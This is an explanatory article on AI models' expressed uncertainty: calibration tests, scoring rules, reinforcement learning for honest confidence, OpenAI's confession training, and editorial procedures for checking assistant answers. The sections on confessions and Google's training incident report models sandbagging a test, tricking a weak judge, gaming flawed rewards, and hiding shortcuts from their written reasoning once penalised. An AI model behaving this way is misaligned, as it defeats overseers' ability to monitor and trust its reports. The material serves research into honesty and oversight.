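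The fall from 87% to 49% is based on only 13 moves, and none of the differences between the AI's own hedges and the description alone was statistically significant. But the gap between how often participants accepted right and wrong moves was significantly larger, by 27 points, with the accurate hedges than with the AI's own. Both kinds of hedge used the same words and made the AI sound about equally unsure, so participants could not have told from the tone which to trust. Participants judged recordings, whereas people working with an AI might learn from experience how reliable its hedges are.

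In ordinary use, hedges seem to have only a slight effect on whether people check. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 exchanges between users and chat assistants. When users responded to a checkable claim or recommendation, they questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time. After an uncertain reply, users were slightly more inclined to check, for example by asking "What is your source?", than to tell the assistant it was wrong. This is only an association, and a language model classified the users' messages.

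Checking in this study also means asking the same assistant, because the records don't show whether anyone opened a source. About 32% of the replies appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address for users to open.

### A test for balance

The developers' tests vary the political slant of a request and check that the replies stay equally helpful. A test for false balance keeps the request the same, varies the strength of the evidence, and checks that the conclusion changes accordingly. An assistant that always replied "there are good points on both sides" might do well on the first kind of test, especially with a lenient grader, but it would fail the second.

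An invented question works best because the model can't have learned the answer in training. Suppose a tester asks whether a fictional coating called Varnel protects boat hulls from rust. In the prompt, the tester gives the coating a 50% chance of working before any trials, then describes four independent trials, each with an 80% chance of reaching the right verdict. The tester requests a paragraph in favor, an equally long paragraph against, and a one-sentence conclusion with a probability. Only the trial results change between versions of the prompt.

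The correct probability follows from the odds. Each favorable trial multiplies the odds that the coating works by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each unfavorable trial divides them by 4. With $f$ favorable and $u$ unfavorable trials,

$$\text{odds} = 4^{\,f-u}$$

Three favorable trials and one unfavorable trial give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. The table compares the correct figures with those of two hypothetical assistants.

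| Trials for and against | Correct probability | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 99.6% | 60% | 97% |
| 3 and 1 | 94% | 55% | 88% |
| 2 and 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 and 3 | 6% | 45% | 12% |
| 0 and 4 | 0.4% | 40% | 3% |

Both assistants write two fair paragraphs every time. The first assistant's figures are in the right order, so relabelling could correct them, but someone who reads only one reply will conclude that the evidence is mixed. The second assistant is slightly too cautious, but its readers will still reach the right conclusion.

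To rule out other explanations, the tester can reverse the order of the trials, or word the question as a supporter or a critic of the coating would. Neither change should affect the conclusion. To check that the wording matches the figure, someone who sees only the final sentence, with the figure removed, can estimate how likely the coating sounds to work. A question of value is also worth including, such as whether a town should spend public money on the coating instead of on its library. Better trial results should change what the assistant says about rust, but they can't settle what the town ought to care about.

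Testers should vary the evidence in more than one way, because a model may respond to one kind of change and miss another. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, the models made more errors and stated more uncertainty when the instructions were vaguer. Adding similar-looking pieces raised errors from 19% to 50%, but stated uncertainty barely changed. A tester who had tried only vague instructions would have concluded that the models' doubt tracked the difficulty of the task. With the coating, a tester could vary the quality of the trials as well as their number, or replace four trials with four news reports about the same trial, which should count as one trial.

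A test that supplies the evidence measures how well a model weighs it. The model might pass and still give a falsely balanced answer about vaccines if its training taught it to be cautious on sensitive topics. The tester therefore also needs to ask real questions that are about equally sensitive, some settled and some that specialists still dispute, making the same request for both sides each time. Readers who don't know the subjects can then try to tell the settled questions from the open ones, using only the model's conclusions.

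## Training models to report doubt accurately

A prompt can draw only on what a model has already learned, and developers often judge models by tests that reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing scores higher on average than abstaining, however small the chance of being right. For example, a model with a 10% chance of getting a date right earns an average of 0.1 points by guessing and nothing by abstaining.

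Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, methods and models, so the incentive to guess affects the models people use.

Ranking models by accuracy can also make an improvement look like a setback. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by the same team, tested four models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. It then tested a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The published scores imply that the share of questions GPT-5 answered wrong fell from 44% to 14%, while the share it answered right fell from 49% to 42%. A ranking by accuracy would therefore place GPT-5 lower with the safeguard, even though it made about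 a third as many errors.

### A penalty for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering pays when this is above zero. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$.

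With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses three points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it is worth giving. One with a 60% chance loses 0.6 points on average.

Explaining the scoring rule in the prompt helped somewhat. With a one-point penalty for errors, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18, and adding the safeguard raised it to 0.30. But when the penalty was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered. A model can follow the rule only as well as it can estimate its own chance of being right.

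Developers can also build the penalty for wrong answers into reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and gradually shifts the model toward the kinds that score well. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a fixed penalty gives each model a single confidence threshold for answering. With a one-point penalty, a model learns to answer when it is at least 50% confident, which may suit a pub quiz but not a question about drug doses. The paper's method instead trains one model to follow whatever confidence target the user states.

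### Why squared error rewards an honest figure

A confidence figure lets each user decide afterwards which answers are too doubtful to use. Training then has to reward honest figures. A scoring rule does this if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and statisticians call such a rule proper.

The squared error used in the Brier score has this property. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states $q$, the expected penalty is

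$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Changing the stated figure affects only the term $(q-p)^2$, which is smallest when $q = p$.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and training penalizes the model by the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The average penalty is 0.24 if the model states 60%, 0.33 if it states 90%, and 0.28 if it states 40%. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, it would average 0.48 for stating 60% but only 0.40 for stating 100%, so training would push the model to state 100%.

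The squared error is closely related to the penalty for wrong answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the model's score over every possible confidence threshold, treating the model as answering whenever its stated confidence meets the threshold. If each score is scaled to stay within fixed limits, the average is equivalent to one point for a right answer minus the squared error. A single confidence figure can therefore serve users with very different tolerance for mistakes.

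### When wrong answers pay

The reward must include the point for a right answer. With squared error alone, a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with squared error alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions. Models trained with flawed rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

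Adding one point for a right answer removes the problem. If the model's stated confidence equals $p$, the probability that its answer is right, the expected reward becomes $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

If the squared error counts double, though, the expected reward is $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$, the chance of being right, is below 50%. On hard questions, the model then gets a higher reward for stating 0% confidence in an answer sure to be wrong than for making an honest attempt.

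Tan and colleagues found this pattern on questions with some of the source material removed.

| Accuracy after training | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

The doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but did little harm on another. A developer could easily miss the partial failures, because wrong answers with low confidence on hard questions look like honest doubt. Comparing the model's accuracy with that of a model trained only for correctness would reveal the loss.

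### What better rewards achieve

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used the balanced reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. Some prompts left out paragraphs the model needed. The table compares this model with Qwen2.5-7B trained only for correctness.

| | Trained for correctness | Trained for correctness and calibration |
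|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar questions | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE on similar questions | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC on similar questions | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE on six other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC on six other sets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

After training, confidence figures went from useless to moderately informative for finding errors, and most of that improvement carried over to other kinds of question. Calibration carried over less well. An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 is still too high to treat the figures as the actual probability that an answer is correct.

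The team also tested a prompt without the new reward. When they asked the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before giving a figure, its ECE on similar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained for calibration reached 0.09 without writing an analysis and 0.03 with one. The analysis lowered ECE a little in both models, but training for calibration lowered it much more.

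Even after this training, a separate model may predict whether a model's answers are right better than the model's own confidence does. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.67. A separate model trained to predict whether answers were right reached 0.78, but this approach requires training and running two models.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used an equivalent reward on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Stating 36% confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.23, so the trained model's stated confidence must have tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

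They also trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning wherever a step seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. If the marker doesn't affect the answer, using it raises the model's expected score when the chance of being right, $p$, is below about 57%, because $3.5p$ then exceeds $5p - 2(1-p)$.

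After training, the marker appeared with 58.7% of wrong answers, up from 38.0%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of this gain may come from formatting, because the model gave its final answer in the required form only 58.9% of the time before training and almost always afterwards.

### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

Training can also target faithful calibration, where prompts alone had brought limited gains. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) added a reward that depends partly on how well the model judges its own performance.

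They first taught the model to attach a confidence score to each sentence. They then trained it on 2,000 factual questions, repeating these steps.

1. The model answers the same question several times, with a score for every sentence.
2. The training program estimates the model's intrinsic confidence in each sentence from how consistent the sampled answers are.
3. It calculates the share of sentences whose stated score is close to that estimate. If three sentences out of four are close, the reply's faithfulness is 0.75.
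4. The model predicts the faithfulness of its own reply, without seeing the calculated figure.
5. The program strengthens the replies that score better than the others, with extra weight for faithful replies that the model judged accurately.

The accuracy of the model's judgment is

$$Z = 1 - (\text{predicted faithfulness} - \text{actual faithfulness})^2$$

If a reply is more faithful than the group's average, the program multiplies that advantage by $1 + Z$. Suppose a reply has a faithfulness of 0.75 and an advantage of 0.20. The advantage grows to about 0.40 if the model predicts a faithfulness of 0.70, but only to 0.35 if it predicts 0.25. Replies with below-average faithfulness get no extra weight, so good self-judgment can't make up for an unfaithful reply. The reward also covers correctness, agreement between confidence and correctness, and format.

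A separate step turns the scores into hedges. Another language model receives the reply, a choice of hedges suited to each sentence's score, and any details about the audience or style. It rewrites the reply, for example by adding "probably" to one sentence and leaving the next one plain. A developer can change the style without repeating the training.

The table shows average faithfulness across ten sets of questions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

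| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Metacognitive prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With scores rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 63%" is for Qwen, which scored 0.83, compared with 0.51 under standard reinforcement learning. Llama's gain on the same comparison was about 9%. Both small models beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.70 with a metacognitive prompt.

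It is less clear how much the self-judgment contributed. In the example above, a prediction that was off by 50 points still received most of the extra weight. Standard reinforcement learning gave faithful replies no extra weight, so some of the improvement could come from rewarding faithfulness more strongly. A better comparison would double the advantage of every faithful reply, regardless of how well the model had judged it.

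Greater faithfulness also did not guarantee that confidence matched correctness. Llama's Brier score, which here compares intrinsic confidence with correctness (lower is better), was 0.26 with metacognitive feedback and 0.20 with standard reinforcement learning. Accuracy was about 41% in both cases, and a constant confidence of 41% would have scored about 0.24. For Qwen, metacognitive feedback scored better, at 0.19 compared with 0.26. Someone who wants hedges to reveal errors would still need to test directly whether they do.

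### Confessions

Confidence scores don't cover every fault in a model's reply. The model may break an instruction or take a forbidden shortcut and still produce a reply that looks right. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report such faults in a second output, called a confession.

After the model has answered, another message prompts it to list the instructions the answer should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores this report only for honesty. Admitting a fault in the report doesn't lower the reward for the original answer, so hiding the fault earns no extra reward.

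In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but some of these counts were wrong. The labels could fool a grader that was bad at counting. The confession said that the letter had failed this requirement.

OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4% across tests designed to provoke misbehavior. This is the share of all answers in which the model broke an instruction and did not confess. Because the total includes answers with no violation, the rate doesn't show how often the model confessed when it had misbehaved. The full paper, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* by Joglekar and colleagues, puts the average confession rate in those cases at about 74%.

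The two figures are compatible because most answers followed the instructions. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, breaks an instruction in 170 of them and confesses in 126 of those cases. Its confession rate is 74%, and the 44 violations it doesn't confess are 4.4% of all answers. The 74% figure is the relevant one for someone who already suspects a violation, and it means the model fails to confess about one violation in four.

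### What confession training changed

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, its confessions rarely reported misbehavior, either before or after training. When it had misbehaved, its confessions after training were more likely to report clearly that it had failed an instruction, and less likely to report that it was unsure.

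Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model was told in its prompt that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent misses, the confession acknowledged that answers were wrong but not that they were meant to keep the score down.

Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor, a program that looks for signs of particular behavior. In many cases, the monitor did worse with a confession than with the model's written reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. Many of these tests looked for the influence of a hint or bias, which confessions are not designed to report. Confessions also follow a fixed format, so they may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

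Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Showing how the model cheated is often simpler than inventing a convincing defence, and a judge can check one admitted fault more easily than it can search the whole answer for faults. In an experiment with a weak judge, the model increasingly tricked the judge about its answers, but the rate at which it confessed to those failures rose to nearly 100%.

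Outside criticism has focused on whether training made the model more honest or just better at writing confessions. The model already confessed fairly well before training, and the tests gave it little obvious reason to lie in a confession. More thorough reports would raise the scores even if honesty stayed the same. The evidence would be more convincing if the model had given dishonest confessions before training.

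Other attempts to train honest self-reports also give reason for caution. Researchers at Anthropic tried to create a separate output reserved for honest statements, but this worked no better than making the assistant more honest in general and then asking it for an honest statement. Training a model on self-reports also seems to have little effect if it would already have answered the questions honestly.

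OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not recognise its mistake. A confession can reveal that the model invented a source, if the model has some record of doing so, but it is much less likely to reveal a factual mistake the model has learned, such as the wrong date for a bridge.

### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also hide a problem that the model had been reporting. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning.

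Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall does not show that the model took fewer shortcuts.

A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and leaving out a sentence may be much easier than solving a hard problem properly. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

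If graders give extra points for "I could be mistaken" during training, a model can earn them by adding the phrase to every answer. Its hedges would then become more common but no more useful for finding errors. If graders prefer confident answers, as many reward models do, training can remove the hedges and leave the mistakes in place.

The squared-error reward avoids this because it scores the model's stated confidence against the outcome, so the model gets a higher reward for being confident when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong. Confession training is meant to do the same by rewarding accurate reports, but it depends on how the judge scores them. If the judge gave higher marks to apologetic confessions, the model would learn to apologise rather than report accurately.

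### What counts as ground truth

Each method needs something to compare the model's doubt with.

| Method | What training compares the doubt with | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Error penalties and squared error | Whether the answer is right, according to a key or a reliable grader | Mistakes in the key or grading |
| Metacognitive feedback | Agreement among the model's own answers, with separate rewards for correctness | Errors the model repeats every time |
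| Confessions | A judge's assessment of the report and its evidence | Faults that neither the model nor the judge recognises |

An answer key is easy to get for school arithmetic but much harder to get for a legal opinion or a ten-page report. For a forecast, the answer eventually becomes known, but training may have to wait months for it. Mistakes in the key also affect the confidence a model learns to state. If a grader rejects one right answer in twenty, a model that is always right earns the most reward by stating 95% confidence.

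Developers also have to decide how a model should reply to unanswerable questions. When a question lacks a necessary detail, a model could say "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or offer a guess with confidence near zero. Tan and colleagues leave open which reply training should encourage.

OpenAI can train confessions without labels showing whether the model broke an instruction, because the judge rewards reports that are complete and backed by evidence. This makes the method usable on many more tasks, but measuring how often the confessions are true still requires independently checked cases.

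Developers can't check a model's answers to some questions. No answer key can settle how a town should weigh a library against a boat coating, and nobody knows whether a model has experiences. Developers can still train a model to sound uncertain about such questions, but it will learn whatever level of uncertainty they choose.

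## Building a review procedure

Most people who rely on a model can't retrain it, so they have to decide what to do with the doubt it already expresses. Suppose a travel guide publisher asks an assistant for a thousand facts, such as when a bridge opened, what a museum charges and when the last bus leaves. The editors can print each answer as it stands, check it first, or leave it out.

### Start with the decision

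The right choice depends on how likely an answer is to be wrong and how much a mistake would cost. If $p$ is the chance of error, $L$ the cost of a printed mistake and $c$ the cost of a check that would catch it, checking is cheaper on average than printing the answer unchecked when

$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a check costs £4 and a printed mistake costs £50 in complaints and corrections, the editors should check any answer with more than an 8% chance of being wrong. They should leave a fact out if doing without it would cost less than either checking it or risking a mistake.

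Expressed doubt matters to this decision only if it can move the chance of error across the threshold. With the hedge rates from Sadi and colleagues' study, an assistant that is wrong 30% of the time would be wrong in about 49% of its hedged answers and 27% of its unhedged ones. Both are far above the 8% threshold, so the editors should check every answer. If a mistake cost only £12, the threshold would be 33%, and it would make sense to check only the hedged answers.

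The editors should agree in advance on how the model's doubt may affect their review. They can reasonably use it to decide to check an answer they would otherwise have skipped, or to check one sooner when time is short. They shouldn't reject an answer because of doubt alone, since about half of the hedged answers here are right. If the stakes call for a check, they should do it even when the answer sounds confident.

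### The steps

1. Write down the decision, the cost of a mistake, and what each kind of doubt may change.
2. Collect past answers with known outcomes, including sound ones, and measure how often each kind of doubt appears on right and wrong answers.
3. Plant some errors to find out how many the reviewers miss.
4. Score each answer for correctness before reading its caveats.
5. Have the model name a checkable fault, and let it reply that it has no specific concern.
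6. Check the fault and the answer itself by some means other than asking the model.
7. Record whether the fault was real, and use the record to decide which kinds of doubt deserve attention.

### Preparing the past cases

The editors should draw past answers at random and look up every one. A publisher probably has a file of readers' corrections, but it contains only mistakes, so it can't show how often hedges appear on right answers. Suppose the editors end up with 100 wrong and 100 right answers, and hedges appear on 25 of the wrong ones and 11 of the right ones. Hedges are then 2.3 times as common on wrong answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 4.4. A trial of this size can show that hedges are more common on wrong answers, but it can't give a precise estimate of how much more common.

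Each signal needs its own comparison. If the assistant gives both hedges and percentages, the editors can check whether hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged answers with similar percentages. If they aren't, the hedges add no information about errors beyond what the percentages provide.

The questions and the answer key need checking too. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, 14 of the 142 questions referred to answer options that the prompt didn't include. The models got the supposedly complete versions of these questions wrong 91.8% of the time. Removing those 14 questions lowered the error rate on complete questions from 39.1% to 34.1%. A mistake in the key can be harder to spot, but one clue is that several models give the same "wrong" answer.

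An editor might plant an error by changing "1932" to "1930" in a correct answer and returning the answer to the review queue. Suppose the reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors and also find 60 real ones. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 75 real errors, and the reviewers missed about 15. The editors need a list of the planted errors so that none gets printed.

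AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a similar check on a program that detects cheating by AI models. It tested the program on cases of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how many the program missed. Because some cheating could still go undetected, AISI treated the program's counts as lower bounds.

Planted errors are a poor test of whether the assistant's doubt tracks its own errors. The assistant would have answered 1932, so it may easily detect that 1930 is wrong, whereas its real errors are answers it was likely to give. The editors should report results for planted and real errors separately.

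When scoring the trial, different people should mark the answers and record the doubt, so that neither judgment affects the other.

### From a caveat to a check

In daily use, the editors could ask, "Which fact in this answer is most likely to be wrong, and what would show that it's wrong? If you have no specific concern, say so." A reply such as "details may vary" gives them nothing to check, so it shouldn't affect the decision.

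An editor has to check the whole answer, because it can be wrong for a reason the model didn't name. The editor's log might look like this.

| Answer | Named fault | Result of the check | Fault real? | Answer wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1930 | 1930 may be the year the arch closed | An official history gives 1932 for the opening | Yes | Yes |
| The museum closes on Mondays | Summer hours may differ | The museum keeps the same hours all year | No | No |
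| The last bus leaves at 11:40 | The timetable may have changed this year | The timetable is the same, but the last bus leaves at 11:10 | No | Yes |
| The tower is 96 metres high | None | The architect's drawings give 69 metres | – | Yes |

An editor who checked only whether the timetable had changed would have approved the wrong bus time. Editors would have missed the error about the tower if they had reviewed only the answers in which the model named a fault.

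After a few months, the editors can use the log to see which concerns are worth following up. For example, "the timetable may have changed" might prove right in 3 of 90 cases, and "two places share this name" in 14 of 40. The editors could then prioritize the second concern. Before ignoring the first, they should check whether answers that raised it were often wrong for other reasons.

### What hedges find in 1,000 answers

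Suppose 300 of the thousand answers are wrong, and the assistant hedges 24.7% of its wrong answers and 11.1% of its right ones, as in the study by Sadi and colleagues.

| | Hedged | Not hedged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 74 | 226 | 300 |
| Right | 78 | 622 | 700 |
| Total | 152 | 848 | 1,000 |
| Share wrong | 49% | 27% | 30% |

If the reviewers catch every error in the 152 hedged answers, they will find about 74. They would find about 46 in a random sample of the same size. Using hedges to choose which answers to check is therefore much more productive, but about 226 errors remain in the unchecked answers. The error rate among those answers is 27%, only slightly lower than the 30% the editors started with.

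The unhedged answers need sampling too. The small rise in accepted errors in the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues suggests that readers may trust these answers more after seeing hedges elsewhere. Suppose the editors can make only 152 checks and use 50 of them on unhedged answers chosen at random. They would find about 63 errors instead of 74, but they would also learn roughly how common errors are among the unhedged answers. If 13 of the 50 are wrong, the error rate in that group is probably between 16% and 40%, or between about 135 and 335 errors in total.

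Editors usually need a larger sample to show that a group of answers is good enough to print unchecked. If they will tolerate an error rate of 2%, they need about 150 checks in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher.

Sampling also keeps the validation up to date. Editors who check only hedged answers won't see the unhedged errors, so they can't tell whether the assistant has started hedging fewer of its mistakes.

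Reviewers have to scale up the error counts before comparing them, because they check a larger share of the hedged answers than of the unhedged ones. In the example, they would find about 50 errors in 102 of the 152 hedged answers, and about 13 in 50 of the 848 unhedged ones. Scaling both up gives about 74 hedged and 220 unhedged errors, so the assistant hedges about 25% of its errors. The unscaled counts would put that figure at 79%.

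### Alternatives to asking the same model

Other ways of finding errors have different costs and blind spots.

| Method | Extra cost | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Ten more answers, for ten samples | Errors the model makes every time |
| A different model | One more answer | Errors both models make |
| A test, such as running code | Writing the test, then very little per run | Anything the test doesn't cover |
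| A source | Minutes of someone's time | Outdated facts and errors copied between sources |
| A human expert | Usually the most per answer | Mistakes common in the field, and slips in long or dull material |

Repeated sampling is easy to automate, but agreement among a model's answers can be a weak sign that they are right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that graduate students had collected by asking GPT-4.1 models the same hard questions 50 times each. On graduate-level science questions, there were 77% of cases in which at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases. Checking only the other cases would have missed about 70% of the errors.

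GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a smaller test on newer Claude models had mixed results. When at least 80% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 20% of the time, compared with 37% overall. For the larger Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 36% and 42%. In a simulation with the GPT-4.1 data, stopping sampling as soon as a clear majority emerged used 60% fewer samples without increasing errors.

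One answer from a second model may be more useful for finding the first model's errors than ten answers from the first model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) compared these two methods and a third, asking the second model directly whether the first model's answer was right. The table shows each method's AUROC for identifying errors.

| Questions | Ten samples from the first model | One answer from a second model | Second model asked "is this right?" |
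|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Trivia with a source text | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Trivia without a source text | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| School arithmetic | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The second model was much more useful when it answered the question afresh than when it judged the existing answer. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the difference may not carry over to larger ones. The second model was also more accurate than the first in every pair in the table. A team with a clearly better second model might do best to use it from the start.

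Two models can also make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

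In the travel guide example, suppose a second assistant also gets 300 of the thousand facts wrong. Both are wrong on 180 of the same facts, and they give the same wrong answer on 108 (60%) of those. They then disagree on 312 facts. By checking those, the editors would find 192 of the first assistant's errors. They would find about 117 with the same number of checks if they started with hedged answers and then sampled unhedged ones. But the assistants agree on the other 688 facts, and 108 of those shared answers are wrong.

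*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) also treats agreement between models as weak evidence that an answer is right and disagreement as strong evidence that someone should check it. In one example, from a test of many models on the same application, a faulty translation went unnoticed until the team tried a second model to save money and the two models disagreed. Disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, though, and sometimes both outputs are acceptable.

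Adding more models brings less new information than their number suggests. If $k$ models have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth roughly

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so nine votes were worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5. They recommend measuring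 shared errors on a small set of trusted examples before relying on a panel's votes.

Even a different kind of model may not give an independent opinion. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, even at high effort. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) explains that if every available model gets the same 5% of questions wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 95% of the time. Across 67 models, it found some open-ended mathematics and coding questions that none of them got right. It found almost no such questions in a multiple-choice science test, but some appeared when the same test was given without the options. With four options and 67 models, at least one model will often pick the right option by luck.

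Tests and sources can catch errors that all the models share, provided they don't come from the same place as the error. If the assistant writes a program to calculate bus fares and also writes the tests, it may misunderstand the child discount in both, and the program will pass. An editor should work out a few fares from the published price list and test the program against those instead. Similarly, two websites that give the same opening date may both have copied it from a third. The assistant's citations can be useful starting points, but someone has to open the page and check whether it supports the answer.

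Experts can judge answers that no test or single source can settle. They should write down their own answer before seeing the assistant's, because a fluent explanation may sway them. To save the experts' time, the editors can use a second model to find disagreements and settle most of them with sources. They can then send an expert only the unsettled disagreements and any answers where a mistake would be serious. They should also put a small random sample of the answers on which the models agree through the same checks, because both models may make the same mistake.

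### When nobody can check the answer soon

Some of the publisher's questions have no answer yet, such as whether a new tram line will open before the guide goes on sale. The editors can record the assistant's probability, the date and exactly what would count as "open", then calculate the Brier score once the outcome is known. They need a batch of forecasts to judge whether the assistant's probabilities are any good, because one outcome is too little evidence. By the time enough outcomes are known, the publisher may have moved to a new model.

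The publisher may also see only some of the outcomes. If the guide lists only restaurants that the assistant recommends, readers' complaints will reveal bad recommendations but not good restaurants that the assistant rejected. The editors could visit a few rejected restaurants, chosen at random, to check for those mistakes.

In the meantime, they can test whether the assistant's answers are consistent, which doesn't require knowing the outcome. Suppose it gives an 80% chance that the tram line will open in time and, in a separate conversation, a 45% chance that it won't. The two figures add up to 125% instead of 100%, so at least one of them must be off by 12.5 points or more. But if the assistant had said 80% and 20%, both figures could still have been badly wrong.

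Changing the order of answer options is another test of this kind. Ding gave two GPT-4.1 models 48 science questions in the original order and two shuffled orders. The larger model's majority answer stayed the same across the orders on 56% of the questions, and the smaller model's on only 35%. An answer that changes with the order needs a check, but a stable answer is only weak evidence that it is correct, because a model can repeat a misconception in every order. Reworded questions also need care, since "Will the line open by April?" and "Will the line be running in April?" can have different correct answers.

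For questions that depend on judgment, such as whether a mountain path is suitable for beginners, the editors could ask a panel of experts. Each expert should answer alone and give reasons before the group discussion, so that the first speaker doesn't sway the others. If five experts are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, perhaps because they all trained at the same climbing school, they count as only about two independent votes under the formula above.

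A panel's answer is also an opinion, which later evidence may overturn. The editors should record how the experts split as well as the majority view. If the panel splits three to two, an assistant that sounds certain either way is probably overconfident, even if it agrees with the majority. If the experts disagree about how much risk a beginner should take, adding more experts won't produce a correct answer.

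### When to validate again

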